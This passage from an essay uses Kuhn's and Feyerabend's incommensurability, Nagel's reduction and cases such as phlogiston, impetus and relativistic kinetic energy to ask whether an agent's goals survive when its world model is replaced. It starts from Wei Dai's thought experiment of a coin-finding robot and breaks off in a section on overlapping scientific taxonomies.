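# Incommensurability, Meaning Change and Kuhn Loss: Whether Goals Survive a Change of World Model

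## Goals stated in the terms of a world model

In the philosophy of science, two theories are incommensurable when they lack a common measure, mainly because nobody can translate the concepts of one into those of the other. The word comes from Greek geometry, where no unit of length goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, then colleagues at Berkeley, both published the idea in 1962, Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and Feyerabend in the essay "Explanation, Reduction and Empiricism". Both denied that it makes theories incomparable, though readers have often taken them to mean that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* records. People, and some machines, state their goals in terms of what they think the world contains, so a better theory that changes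 what they think it contains also affects their goals.

The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment about a household robot that looks for spare change around its owner's house. The robot's software models the world as everyday objects such as coins, sofas, people and pets. These objects have shapes and colours but no smaller parts, and they move according to something like school physics, with a crude psychology added for the people and pets. The robot's goal is a formula that takes a description in those terms and returns a score. A prankster then upgrades the robot by replacing its world model with one drawn from modern particle physics. The formula requires a list of objects with shapes and colours, so when it receives particles instead, it returns an error and the whole program crashes.

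A *world model*, or ontology, consists of the kinds of things, states and laws that an agent uses to predict and evaluate outcomes. A *utility function* assigns each state of a world model a number that represents how much the agent wants it. If S is the set of states in the robot's old model, the robot's utility function U assigns a number U(s) to every s in S and to nothing else. The prankster replaced S with a new set S′ that has no members in common with it, so for any state s′ in S′, U(s′) is undefined, not zero. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its goal is no longer well defined because a new world model has replaced the old one. Peter de Blanc coined the phrase and proposed a method for carrying a utility function over to the new model.

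A change of belief within the same model is not an ontological crisis. If the robot looks under the sofa and finds no coin, it moves from one state in S to another, and U scores both. For a similar reason, Dai doubted that losing one's faith in God is much of an ontological crisis. The unbeliever's model has the same kinds of things as the believer's, namely gods, a self, other people and inanimate matter, but sets the number of gods to zero. Dai still thought that people are in something like the robot's position. We state our wish for less pain in an everyday model that treats pain as a quantity attached to a person, and physics has no such label.

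The crash shows only that U cannot take the new descriptions as input. The coins are still on the floor. If someone supplied a function f that mapped each arrangement of particles to the household scene it amounts to, U(f(s′)) would be a usable score and the robot could go back to work. Whether the goal survives therefore depends on whether such an f exists and, if there are several, on what determines the right one.

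Whether a goal survives a change of world model depends a good deal on what its old terms stood for, so it helps to distinguish a term's meaning, extension and reference. The *meaning* of "peanut" is roughly what a competent speaker understands by it: an oily, edible seed that comes in a brittle pod. Its *extension* is the set of things it applies to, which is all peanuts. Its *reference* is the relation between the word and the kind of thing it picks out, and that relation can hold even when the speaker's beliefs about the kind are false. A child who thinks peanuts grow on trees still refers to peanuts when asking for them. When the child learns that they ripen underground, the word's meaning changes slightly for the child, but its extension stays the same.

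The extension of "nut", by contrast, depends on who is using the word. Cooks count peanuts and almonds as nuts, but botanists count neither. A household rule against peanuts therefore covers the same food after the family learns some botany, while a rule against nuts has to specify which sense is meant. If a child in the house has a nut allergy, it should be the cook's sense. Philosophers of science use *meaning change* for a change in a term's meaning that happens because the theory that fixes its use has changed. This can change the term's extension too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "planet", which included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's.

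### What changes in a revolution

Kuhn called the thing that scientists replace a *paradigm*, and he used the word loosely. Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one senses of it in his book, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*. Most of them centre on a concrete achievement, such as Newtonian mechanics, that a scientific community adopts as the pattern for its further work. The community's members learn from this achievement which problems are worth setting and what a solution looks like. They also learn what their part of the world consists of, so a paradigm includes a world model.

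Kuhn used the term normal science for work under a paradigm, which consists of solving puzzles that the paradigm more or less guarantees can be solved. If the best researchers repeatedly fail to fit some results into the paradigm, the community loses confidence in it and begins to consider rivals. Kuhn defined a *scientific revolution* as an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of an older one, whereas ordinary research only adds to it. Revolutions can be small. Kuhn noted that astronomers could accept X-rays as one more fact about the world, but for physicists who worked on cathode rays, the discovery destroyed one paradigm and created another. Similarly, whether a discovery causes an ontological crisis would probably depend on whose model it disturbs and whether that agent's goals are stated in terms of the disturbed part.

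Kuhn used "incommensurability" as a collective name for several reasons why the two sides in a scientific revolution never fully engage with each other's views. One reason is that they disagree about which problems a theory must solve and what standards it must meet. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it recorded that particles of matter attract each other without explaining why. Once physicists had accepted the theory, they stopped asking for the cause, until general relativity revived the question and answered it. A goal of the form "explain why such-and-such happens" can therefore stop counting as legitimate even though nobody has achieved it.

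Concepts also change when a new theory keeps most of the old vocabulary but relates the terms to one another in new ways. In Kuhn's view, the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves were not simply or entirely wrong, since part of what they meant by "earth" was a body with a fixed position. Likewise, the laymen who scoffed at Einstein's curved space used "space" to mean something flat. This kind of incommensurability bears most directly on a utility function, because the function takes those concepts as its inputs.

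Kuhn also claimed that scientists on either side of a revolution practise their trades in different worlds, though only "in a sense that I am unable to explicate further". He insisted in the same passage that what they look at has not changed. Where an Aristotelian saw a weight on a chain falling with difficulty, Galileo saw a pendulum. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn conceded that scientists do not talk as if the world had changed. A convert to Copernicus says, "I once took the moon to be a planet, but I was mistaken", and does not say that the moon used to be a planet.

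Dai's robot suggests a modest reading of the claim that the world changes, though not one that Kuhn offered, on which the world model is what changes. The floor and the coins on it are the same after the upgrade, but nothing in the robot's new model corresponds to "coin". Kuhn probably meant more than this, but the modest reading is enough for the question of whether a goal survives, because such a change in the model can already stop a utility function from working.

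"Incommensurable" has another use in ethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes from Kuhn's and Feyerabend's. In this sense, liberty and equality are incommensurable if their worth does not reduce to a common measure. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a choice between two equally successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not appear to be. The person choosing understands both options and can describe them in one language, but has no ranking of them. The robot had the opposite problem, because it had a score for every state of its old model but lost the descriptions to which the scores belonged. An agent could have both problems, but solving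 one would not solve the other.

### Phlogiston and oxygen

The chemical revolution of the 1770s and 1780s shows all this on a manageable scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes that Lavoisier and his associates called their own work a revolution.

Chemists before Lavoisier explained the qualities of substances by a small number of "principles", constituents that pass on a quality to whatever contains them. Phlogiston was the principle of burning. Bodies burned because they were rich in it, and they released it as they burned. A metal heated in air often turns to a dull powder, which chemists called a calx and which resembles an ore. In the phlogiston theory, the calx was an elementary earth, and the metal was that earth combined with phlogiston. Each metal contained a different earth but the same phlogiston, which explained why metals have so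 much more in common than their ores do. Kuhn, who thought the theory much maligned, listed further successes. For instance, it explained why the volume of air decreases when something burns in a closed vessel. The escaping phlogiston was thought to spoil the air's elasticity, much as fire spoils a steel spring.

In 1774 the English clergyman Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected the gas it gave off. He first thought it was nitrous oxide, but by 1775 further tests had persuaded him that it was common air with less phlogiston than usual, or *dephlogisticated air*. This made sense within the theory, because air with little phlogiston has room to take up more, which would explain why things burn unusually well in it.

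Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, had been convinced since at least 1772 that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere; he recorded as much in a sealed note that he left with the French Academy. He too misjudged the new gas to begin with, reporting in 1775 that it was air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. This was oxygen. Burning, on his account, is combination with oxygen, and no phlogiston leaves the burning body because there is none to leave. Metals and calxes changed places:

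- Phlogiston chemistry: metal = calx + phlogiston
- Lavoisier's chemistry: calx = metal + oxygen

So Lavoisier struck one item off the list, as Dai's unbeliever does with gods, but he also reclassified others. Metals, previously thought to be compounds, were now classed as elements, and calxes, previously thought to be elements, were now classed as compounds. Chemistry also lost, for a time, its explanation of why metals are so much alike. Most of his contemporaries decided within a decade that his theory fitted the facts better, though Priestley never accepted it.

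Lavoisier replaced a false model with one that was also partly false. To the end of his life he held that oxygen was a "principle of acidity", and that oxygen gas formed only when this principle united with caloric, the matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s. Even an agent that had carefully rewritten its goals in Lavoisier's terms in 1780 would have had to rewrite them again.

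### Three fates of a goal

Suppose a hypothetical chemist believes in phlogiston in 1776 and accepts Lavoisier's theory some years later. The way her goals are sorted below does not come from Kuhn or Feyerabend.

She wants to fill as many bottles as she can with the gas that comes off the heated red calx of mercury. This goal *carries over intact*, meaning that it ranks outcomes in the new model without her having to choose anything the old goal left open. Her recipe picks out the same bottles as before, whatever she now believes is in them, so ten bottles are still better than nine. In the notation used for the robot, any reasonable f will put the outcomes in the same order.

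She would also like the air in her laboratory to contain as little phlogiston as possible. Under the old theory, she could rank every kind of air by how little phlogiston it contained, and a candle was a fair test of the ranking. Lavoisier's chemistry offers her at least two replacements for this measure, the proportion of oxygen gas in the air and how well a candle burns in it. Both rank Priestley's gas above common air, but they disagree about nitrous oxide, which contains no free oxygen and yet keeps a candle alight. A goal like this *carries over with a choice*, meaning that she can restate it in the new model in several ways, none of which the old goal singles out.

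Her last goal is to own a flask of pure phlogiston. This goal *lapses*, meaning that it no longer ranks any of the outcomes possible under the new model. Lavoisier's chemistry contains no phlogiston, so no outcome comes closer to success than any other. She may score every outcome at zero or decline to score them, but either way the goal gives her no reason to choose one action over another. If she wanted the flask only to sell it, she still wants the money.

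## Whether a new theory contains the old one

Phlogiston chemistry failed outright, and some goals failed with it. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, however, and Kuhn granted that relativity explains why it works so well for them by showing that Newton's predictions are accurate to within the precision of the instruments that check them, as long as bodies move slowly compared with light. Many people conclude that Newton's theory is a special case of relativity. If so, relativity poses little risk to an agent that states its goals in Newton's terms, because whatever those goals mention will still exist among slow bodies.

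### Reduction and correspondence

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the strict version of this idea. In his sense of *reduction*, a scientist reduces an older theory to a newer one by deriving the older laws from the newer ones, given a description d of the conditions under which the older theory worked:

T_new and d together entail T_old.

Nagel added that the terms of the older science keep the meanings its own procedures gave them, whether or not anyone reduces that science to another.

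An older theory often has words that the newer one lacks, and Nagel allowed two ways of supplying them. A scientist can define the old word in the new vocabulary, or add a factual hypothesis that the property it names is present wherever some property described by the new theory is. In Nagel's example from the science of heat, the Boyle–Charles law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but mechanics has no word for temperature. The law follows if one adds the hypothesis that temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Nagel insisted that "temperature" must keep the meaning it had before anyone brought in molecules. A physicist who redefines it as molecular energy derives a sentence that looks like the old law but has a different meaning.

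Heinz Post, another philosopher of science, asked for less. In "Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics" (1971), he held that an acceptable new theory must turn into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the predecessor well. This *correspondence principle* concerns limits. For example, as a body's speed shrinks relative to the speed of light, the relativistic formulas for its motion approach Newton's, though for a moving body the two need not match exactly. *Are Physical Theories Incommensurable?* (Solanki, 2022) describes how some physicists arrange their whole subject as a cube, with theories at the corners and limits along the edges. Letting the speed of light go to infinity leads from special relativity to classical mechanics, and letting Planck's constant go to zero leads from quantum mechanics to classical mechanics.

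Nagel's and Post's hopes about theories suggest a similar hope about goals, though neither was writing about them. Suppose an agent's old model worked well in some domain, such as the motion of slow bodies. If the old laws reappear in the new model for that domain, the old states presumably do too, along with the function f that the household robot needed. The score U(f(s′)) should then rank outcomes in that domain just as U did. This argument needs both halves of Nagel's account, because the derivation recovers the laws and constancy of meaning ensures that the words in those laws still stand for the things the agent wanted.

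### Feyerabend's argument

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend made Nagel's account one of his main targets. He began with Galileo's law that a body falling near the ground accelerates at a constant rate. In Newton's theory the earth's pull weakens with height, so a stone 100 metres up accelerates about 0.003% more slowly than one at the surface. Galileo could not have noticed the difference, but a deduction of his law would have to yield it exactly. Newton's laws and a true description of the earth instead entail a law that contradicts Galileo's. Deriving Galileo's law would require the false premise that the pull is the same at every height.

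The usual answer is that explanation only has to be approximate. Feyerabend found this curious, because strict deduction was the core of the account he was criticising, and dropping it means giving up the account. He also thought a good new theory ought to contradict the old one. If scientists accepted only theories consistent with those already in use, they would reject a new theory that fitted all the same facts merely because the old one came first.

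His main argument is about meaning, and it would apply even if the numbers matched perfectly. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A term gets its meaning from the theory whose principles govern its use.
2. Some of the principles that govern the central terms of the old theory are inconsistent with the new theory.
3. So nobody can define those terms in the vocabulary of the new theory, or connect them to it by a factual hypothesis that is true if the new theory is.
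4. So nobody can deduce the old laws, with their old meanings, from the new theory.

The opening premise is bold because Feyerabend applied it even to reports of observation. He separated what causes an observer to utter a sentence from what the sentence means. Nobody can learn what voltage is by watching a voltmeter's needle or studying its mechanism without a theory that connects the needle to voltage. If the theory changes, the reading needs a new interpretation. Phlogiston chemists who weighed a substance before and after burning it took the difference to be the phlogiston gained or lost, but a modern chemist does not interpret the same measurements that way. Feyerabend saw no reason to treat a human observer's reports differently from a voltmeter's readings.

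His most careful example is *impetus*. Aristotle held that whatever moves needs a mover that keeps acting on it. A cart behind a horse fits this, but a thrown stone does not, because it flies on after the hand has let go. Some medieval writers answered that the hand gives the stone an inner force, its impetus, which pushes it along until the air and the stone's weight wear the force down. The theory therefore has its own law of inertia: the impetus of a body in empty space remains constant when no outer force acts on the body.

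The impetus account looks like Newton's first law and predicts the same motion. The proposed measure of impetus was mass times velocity, which Newtonians call momentum. An investigator could check it roughly by stopping the moving body in soft wax and examining the result. If matching numbers and observations were enough for reduction, this would be an ideal case.

Feyerabend argued that Newton's physics does not contain the impetus theory, because impetus is supposed to cause the stone's motion, whereas momentum is a result of it. Suppose a Newtonian defines impetus as the force that keeps a lone stone moving. By Newton's second law, a body moving at constant velocity has no net force on it, so the impetus would be zero when it should be positive. Putting the stone in a resisting medium could give a positive force, but the impetus law is about empty space. Nagel's other method, connecting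 the two terms by a hypothesis, also fails. The hypothesis "impetus = momentum" implies that something is pushing wherever there is momentum, but in Newton's physics steady motion needs no push.

The classical theory of heat defines the ratio of two temperatures using an ideal engine that runs reversibly between a hotter and a colder level. The ratio equals the heat the engine takes in at the hotter level divided by the heat it gives up at the colder, and it must be the same whatever substance the engine works with. According to Feyerabend, these conditions together entail the strict second law of thermodynamics, which allows no exceptions. In the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, heat fluctuates back and forth between the two levels, so the strict law is false and nothing has exactly the property the classical definition specifies. Nagel's hypothesis connecting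 temperature with molecular energy is then false too, if "temperature" keeps its classical sense as he required.

Feyerabend's third example, mass, is the most disputed. In classical physics a body's mass does not depend on its motion. In relativity, he wrote, mass is a relation between the body and a coordinate system, so a value for it is incomplete unless one specifies the system. Measurements of slow bodies give the same figure in both theories, but he denied that they measure the same thing. An exact definition of the classical concepts in relativistic terms would imply that light travels infinitely fast.

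This describes only one of the quantities that physicists have called mass, the "relativistic mass" that grows with speed. A body's rest mass is the same in every coordinate system. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory*, therefore turned the example against Feyerabend and Kuhn, arguing that special relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of the object. The philosopher Hartry Field made famous a further question, which quantity Newton's word "mass" referred to. Delhôtel, in *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, argues that looking at mass alone will not settle whether Newtonian mechanics is a limiting case of relativity. That seems right, and it makes impetus the better example, because the concepts differ there even though the amounts agree exactly.

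### Zero extension

If Newton's theory is true, nothing fits the description of impetus. Feyerabend wrote in 1962 that such a concept has "zero magnitude, or zero denotation" from the standpoint of Newton's theory. He later described this as *zero extension*, meaning the new theory implies that the old concept applies to nothing.

This is a problem for a utility function defined in the old theory's terms. Suppose a medieval gunner (the example is not Feyerabend's) wants his cannonballs to have as much impetus as possible, and then learns Newton's physics. If "impetus" keeps its old meaning, he must conclude that no cannonball has any. His utility function U is still defined, but it gives every shot the same score. The cannonballs fly exactly as before, but his goal has lapsed, like the chemist's wish for pure phlogiston.

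Hardly any gunner would react like this. Most would go on ranking shots by mass times velocity or by their effect on the wall, both of which can still be measured. When a concept turns out to refer to nothing, a goal that depends on it lapses only if the agent wanted the thing itself and would accept no substitute. A gunner who wanted to breach the wall used impetus to predict which shots would do it, and he can now use momentum instead.

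Feyerabend gave a more everyday example, the words "up" and "down". People who thought that anyone on the far side of a round earth would fall off it used "down" for a single direction, the same everywhere in the universe. Newton's space has no such special direction, so nothing is up or down in this sense. Anyone who accepts Newton has to reinterpret the words as relations to a chosen centre, such as the centre of the earth. A wish to hang a lamp higher up survives the change, and so would nearly every wish that people express with these words. The new meaning does not fully settle where someone who hoped to travel upwards for ever should go, because the direction depends on which centre the traveller chooses.

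The argument may also leave too many concepts with nothing to apply to. If every principle containing a term is part of its meaning, one false principle is enough to make the term apply to nothing. Most past theories contained at least one false principle about whatever they discussed, and some current theories probably do too. On this strict reading, the agent's original goals applied to nothing even before it discovered its error, and its revised goals may well apply to nothing now.

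### Kuhn on Newton's laws at low speed

Kuhn challenged the special-case view using the example that seems to support it best. He imagined writing the laws of relativity as a set of statements E₁, E₂ and so on, with variables for position, time, rest mass and the like. Adding the condition that (v/c)² is much less than one lets us derive a new set, N₁, N₂ and so on, whose statements have exactly the form of Newton's laws. Newton's mechanics therefore appears to follow from Einstein's for slow bodies.

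Kuhn called the derivation spurious. The variables in the N's came from the E's, so they still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass, even with the added condition about speed. Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's is convertible with energy, and Kuhn held that the two are different even at low speeds, where they can be measured in the same way. So the N's are a special case of relativity, but they are not Newton's laws. Redefining the variables would turn them into Newton's laws, but that step is not part of the deduction.

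Kuhn's argument does not require every word to have changed its meaning, only that some variables in the N's stand for something Newton was not talking about. It is also better than an argument sometimes made against limits in general. Solanki objects that Planck's constant cannot go to zero because it is a constant, so the limit that is supposed to lead from quantum to classical mechanics makes no sense. The same complaint would apply to making the speed of light infinite, but reaching the Newtonian limit does not require changing the speed of light. Kuhn's condition concerns v/c, which is smaller for a bicycle than for an electron in an accelerator. Solanki also argues that a limit recovers the old equations without recovering their old meanings, which is much the same as Kuhn's point.

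Kuhn did think the derivation explains why Newton's laws seemed to work, and that it justifies a motorist in acting as though the universe were Newtonian. He added that the same type of argument justifies teaching surveyors earth-centred astronomy. He presumably meant the comparison as a criticism, since nobody thinks Copernicus showed Ptolemy to be right about a special case. But it is reassuring about the motorist's goals. If all she wants is to arrive by six, she can go on planning as before, whether or not the N's are really Newton's laws.

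Some defenders of Newton argued instead that his theory, properly understood, had only ever covered the speeds and the degree of precision for which there was evidence, so Einstein had refuted only the rash Newtonians who claimed more for it. Kuhn replied that any theory, even phlogiston, could be saved by restricting it to the facts it had handled well. Under such a restriction, scientists also could not rely on a theory anywhere they had not already tested it, and research would stop. A goal can be protected in the same way. An agent might decide that its old preferences only ever applied to the kinds of situations it had already met. No new theory could then upset them, but they would give the agent no guidance in new situations, where it would need guidance most.

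### Which changes of theory change meaning

Scientists constantly revise their theories. If every revision changed the meaning of every term in a theory, two physicists who seemed to disagree about the mass of a planet might only be using "mass" in different senses. If only some revisions change meanings, Feyerabend needs a rule for telling which ones do. Peter Achinstein, Hilary Putnam and Dudley Shapere all raised versions of this objection in the 1960s.

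Achinstein thought that terms depend on theories in different ways and to different degrees. He found it plausible that a student can understand at least some of a theory's terms before learning its principles. He also thought that two theories that share many terms must be able to contradict each other, and that they could do so only if some of the shared terms meant the same in both. Feyerabend (1965), in *On the ‘meaning’ of scientific terms*, replied that some pairs of competing theories have no element of meaning in common. Attending to degrees of dependence, he said, would only reveal such pairs.

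He accepted that a theory can change without changing the meanings of its terms. A slight adjustment to the strength of gravity, for instance, leaves the meanings of terms in celestial mechanics unchanged. His rule was that meanings change if the new theory implies that none of the old concepts apply to anything, or if it alters the system of classes into which things fall rather than ascribing new properties to things in the existing classes.

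Shapere objected that this rule draws no sharp line between the two sorts of change, because whether a newly discovered particle belongs to a new class or to a new subclass of an old one depends on what the classification is for.

 

Papineau (1996) suggests that philosophers don't need a sharp division between the assumptions that fix a theoretical term's meaning and the rest. Michael Devitt had looked for such a division, while Jerry Fodor had denied that any term gets its meaning from its role in a theory. Papineau finds neither view plausible and holds that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions, but that the imprecision is harmless. If so, there may be no fact about whether "whatever moves needs a mover" was part of the definition of impetus. The word applies to nothing if it was, but otherwise impetus may simply be momentum, badly described. A physicist can drop the word and ignore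 the question. The imprecision matters more to the gunner, because his goal lapses on the first reading and carries over intact on the second.

Shapere also asked whether incommensurable theories could be rivals at all, as Sankey (2006) notes in *Incommensurability*. If two theories share no meanings, nothing in one contradicts anything in the other, and it is hard to see why anyone has to choose between them. This threatens Feyerabend's argument, because his second step requires the old principles to be inconsistent with the new theory, and they can't be if all the words in them have changed their meaning. He faced this difficulty with the word "force", which he had used in the same sense for both theories to show that impetus comes out as zero. He said that if a critic objected that "force" had changed its meaning too, this would only establish his conclusion more quickly. That is true,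 but it would also remove his reason for saying that the theories conflict.

Defenders can reply that the two theories conflict over what the world contains, not just over particular statements. Sankey, in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, doubts that this works without some shared meaning in which to state the conflict. He points out that the objection is much weaker if only some of the vocabulary changes. This restricted version of incommensurability is the one worth keeping. A medieval philosopher and a Newtonian can agree on where the stone landed and how deep a dent it made, but disagree about whether anything was pushing it. Goals about landings and dents would then survive the change of theory, while goals about the push might not.

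### Whether numerical agreement is enough

Karl Popper had already given up the demand for strict deduction. He wrote that Newton's theory explains Galileo's and Kepler's results by correcting them, since we can deduce from it new results that are numerically very close to the old ones but better. J. W. N. Watkins turned this into a test, by which a true new theory explains an old one if it entails laws for the old domain that are at least as strong as the old laws and experimentally indistinguishable from them.

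Feyerabend asked which experiments Watkins had in mind. Better instruments can distinguish between laws that cruder instruments cannot, and by Feyerabend's time observations had refuted Kepler's laws. So one would have to say that the new theory explains the old relative to certain methods of observation. He thought the amended test could handle theories that merely contradict each other, but not incommensurable ones, because their proponents would describe even the observations in different terms.

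His solution was to compare behaviour. He imagined a robot with no sense organs that has a theory and the relevant starting conditions built into it, and creatures that know nothing of the theory but have learned to find their way about by observation. The theory predicts successfully in a given domain if the robot reacts there exactly as the creatures do, whatever either of them means by its reactions.

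Feyerabend's test suits goals better than it suits explanation. An agent's choices reveal its ranking, so if it makes the same choices with the new model as with the old, one could say that the ranking has survived, even if the meanings of its terms have changed. But Feyerabend noted that the robot and the creatures must have the same motivations. He could safely assume this because he was comparing theories. An agent that has just replaced its world model cannot, because it needs to find out whether its motivation is still the same.

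### Ranking options by kinetic energy

A small calculation shows how far numerical agreement goes. It is an illustration and comes from none of the authors above. Suppose an agent ranks options by the kinetic energy of some moving body, the more the better. In Newton's mechanics a body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy

K_old = ½mv².

In special relativity, with m as the rest mass, it has

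K_new = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

For speeds well below that of light, K_new is approximately ½mv²(1 + ¾v²/c²), so the Newtonian value is too low by a fraction of about ¾v²/c². At 300 kilometres per second, a thousandth of the speed of light, that fraction is 7.5 parts in ten million. At 0.6c the approximation is too inaccurate to use, but γ is exactly 1.25, so the new value is 0.25mc² and the Newtonian value is 0.18mc².

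Whether errors of this size disturb a ranking depends on how close the options are. Let U be the old utility and V the new one, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every option in some domain. Suppose also that the old utility put option a above option b by more than 2ε. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε > U(b) + ε ≥ V(b),

so the new utility puts a above b as well. In words, the change can lower a by at most ε and raise b by at most ε, and a gap wider than 2ε survives both. The result extends to gambles, because averaging errors of at most ε cannot produce a larger one. It also limits the damage from a wrong choice. An agent that picks the best option by V loses at most 2ε by the standard of U.

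For bodies that move no faster than 300 kilometres per second and have no more than 45 billion joules of Newtonian kinetic energy (what one kilogram has at that speed), the Newtonian and relativistic formulas differ by at most about 34,000 joules. Both formulas therefore rank two such bodies the same way if their Newtonian energies differ by more than 34,000 joules. The gap would have to exceed 68,000 joules if the errors could go in either direction, but the relativistic value is always higher.

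The ranking of nearly equal options can change. In Newton's mechanics, one kilogram at 300 kilometres per second and four kilograms at 150 have the same kinetic energy, so the old agent is indifferent between them. In relativity, the lighter, faster body has about 25,000 joules more. If the heavier body had 10,000 joules more than the lighter one in Newton's mechanics, relativity would reverse their order. An agent might not care about differences this small, but if it does, the old ranking is not fully preserved even among slow bodies.

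The proof also assumes that U and V score the same options on the same scale. Here, joules provide the scale, and mass and speed identify the options. The household robot had no common scale and no common way to identify options. Before the 2ε result could apply to its old and new scores for a room, someone would have to specify which arrangements of particles count as that room and how many points on the new scale are worth one coin.

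The errors are no longer small outside the old domain. The agent would still rank the speeds of a single body in the same order, because kinetic energy rises with speed under both formulas, but its ranking of gambles can change. Suppose the agent can choose between a body that will certainly move at 0.6c and an even chance that the body will move at 0.8c or stay at rest. The certain option is better under the Newtonian formula, with 0.18mc² against an average of 0.16mc², but the gamble is better under the relativistic formula, with an average of 0.33mc² against 0.25mc².

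It may seem obvious that the agent should now use the relativistic formula. But the old formula has not stopped working as a formula. Anyone who knows a body's rest mass and speed can still compute ½mv², at any speed, and an agent could perfectly well go on maximising it. There are other candidates too. Newtonian kinetic energy also equals p²/2m, where p is momentum, and with relativistic momentum, γmv, that expression gives a third answer. In units of mc², the three compare as follows:

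| Speed | ½mv² | (γ − 1)mc² | p²/2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.00505 |
| 0.6c | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.8c | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

All three approach the same value as the speed falls, so among slow bodies only choices between nearly equal options could show which of them the agent was maximising. A good reason to prefer the relativistic kinetic energy is that it is the energy a body can give up as heat or damage when it stops. An agent that wanted kinetic energy for the sake of the damage should choose it. But the agent's old ranking did not record what it wanted the energy for, so carrying the goal over to high speeds requires a choice among the three that the ranking does not settle.

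Two agents can also agree on every ranking and still value different things. Within classical physics, a gunner who wants impetus and one who wants momentum would rank all cannonballs the same way, since the amounts are equal at every speed. Feyerabend compared impetus to the vital force of an organism. If the first gunner cared about that inner force, he could still rank shots correctly using Newton's physics, but under that physics no shot has the force he wanted.

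## Old categories that cut across new ones

Newton's physics contains no impetus, but Copernican astronomy kept every body that Ptolemy called a planet and only regrouped them. Kuhn later came to see incommensurability as largely a matter of such regrouping, affecting far fewer words than readers of his 1962 book had supposed.

### The words that resist translation

In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn wrote that he and Feyerabend had each claimed that nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Most of them may still be definable. The terms that aren't form a local cluster in which, as Sankey explains, each gets its meaning partly from the others, so a translator cannot deal with them one at a time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student learning the word "liquid" also has to master "solid" and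 "gas". Terms outside the cluster keep their meanings. Kuhn thought they had to, because without a large shared vocabulary nobody could learn the new terms or judge whether to adopt them.

Some commentators regard this as a major change in Kuhn's position, but McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn did not weaken the thesis, since it had been local from the start. On either account, a local thesis allows goals unrelated to the changed theory to survive. For example, a person in 1600 who changed his mind about the planets could still want the same things to eat.

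Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, restricted the claim to kind terms, which are roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an", either alone ("a planet") or in a phrase ("a lump of gold"). A theory's system of kinds is its *taxonomy*, which Kuhn also called its lexicon. Under his *no-overlap principle*, two kinds in a taxonomy may share members only if one includes the other, as mammals include dogs. No dog is a cat, so if people found an animal that was both, they would have to redesign part of the taxonomy rather than just add a word to it.

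Kuhn was still working on the principle when he died in 1996, and the chapters he left appeared in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). According to Bojana Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction* to that volume, he applied it to natural kinds such as ducks and swans but was unsure whether it applied to some of the terms he called singletons. Singletons such as "mass" and "force" belong to no tree of kinds and have no contrasting terms, and physicists learn them together with the laws in which they occur. Mladenović also reports that Kuhn considered singletons the main source of incommensurability in mature science. So the principle works best for words like "planet", and the dispute over Newton's and Einstein's "mass" needs a different treatment.

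### Why the old kind cannot simply be added

Ptolemy's astronomy had seven planets and Copernicus's had six:

- Ptolemy: Sun, Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn
- Copernicus: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn

Five bodies count as planets in both Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy. Copernicus reclassified the Sun as a star, the Moon as a satellite and the Earth as a planet. Suppose one of his followers keeps the old kind under another name, "p-planet", and adds it to the new taxonomy. Mars is then both a planet and a p-planet, although neither kind includes the other, and this overlap breaks Kuhn's no-overlap principle.

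On Kuhn's view, the follower should care because people use kind terms to form expectations. Ptolemy's planets go round the earth and Copernicus's go round the sun, so someone who used both as working kinds would expect Mars to do both. The follower could avoid this by giving up every expectation that went with "p-planet", but then the term would be only a label for seven bodies, not a kind in Kuhn's sense.

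Kuhn also held that what a Copernican means by "planets travel around the sun" can't be expressed in Ptolemy's taxonomy. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet, so in his terms the sentence would have the sun travel around itself. Historians can still learn to talk as Ptolemy did, as they might learn a foreign language, but that doesn't mean they can translate what he said into modern terms.

French has no single sentence for "the cat sat on the mat", an everyday example that Kuhn took from the linguist John Lyons. Depending on the mat, a translator will write *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* or something else, and each word suits only some of the situations in which the English sentence is true. Joining the French words with "or", which Kuhn did not discuss, would not help, because *tapis* also covers carpets that no English speaker would call mats. Someone could tell a household robot in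 French to keep the cat off any particular mat, but an order about mats in general would cover too many things or too few.

### Overlap within a single science

Working scientists seem to ignore the no-overlap principle much of the time. *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* (McDonough, 2003) gives the periodic table as an example. Its division into metals, semimetals and nonmetals cuts across the families in its columns. The family headed by nitrogen, a nonmetal, also contains bismuth, a metal. Biologists sort animals into mammals and reptiles, carnivores and herbivores, males and females, and none of these divisions fits inside another.

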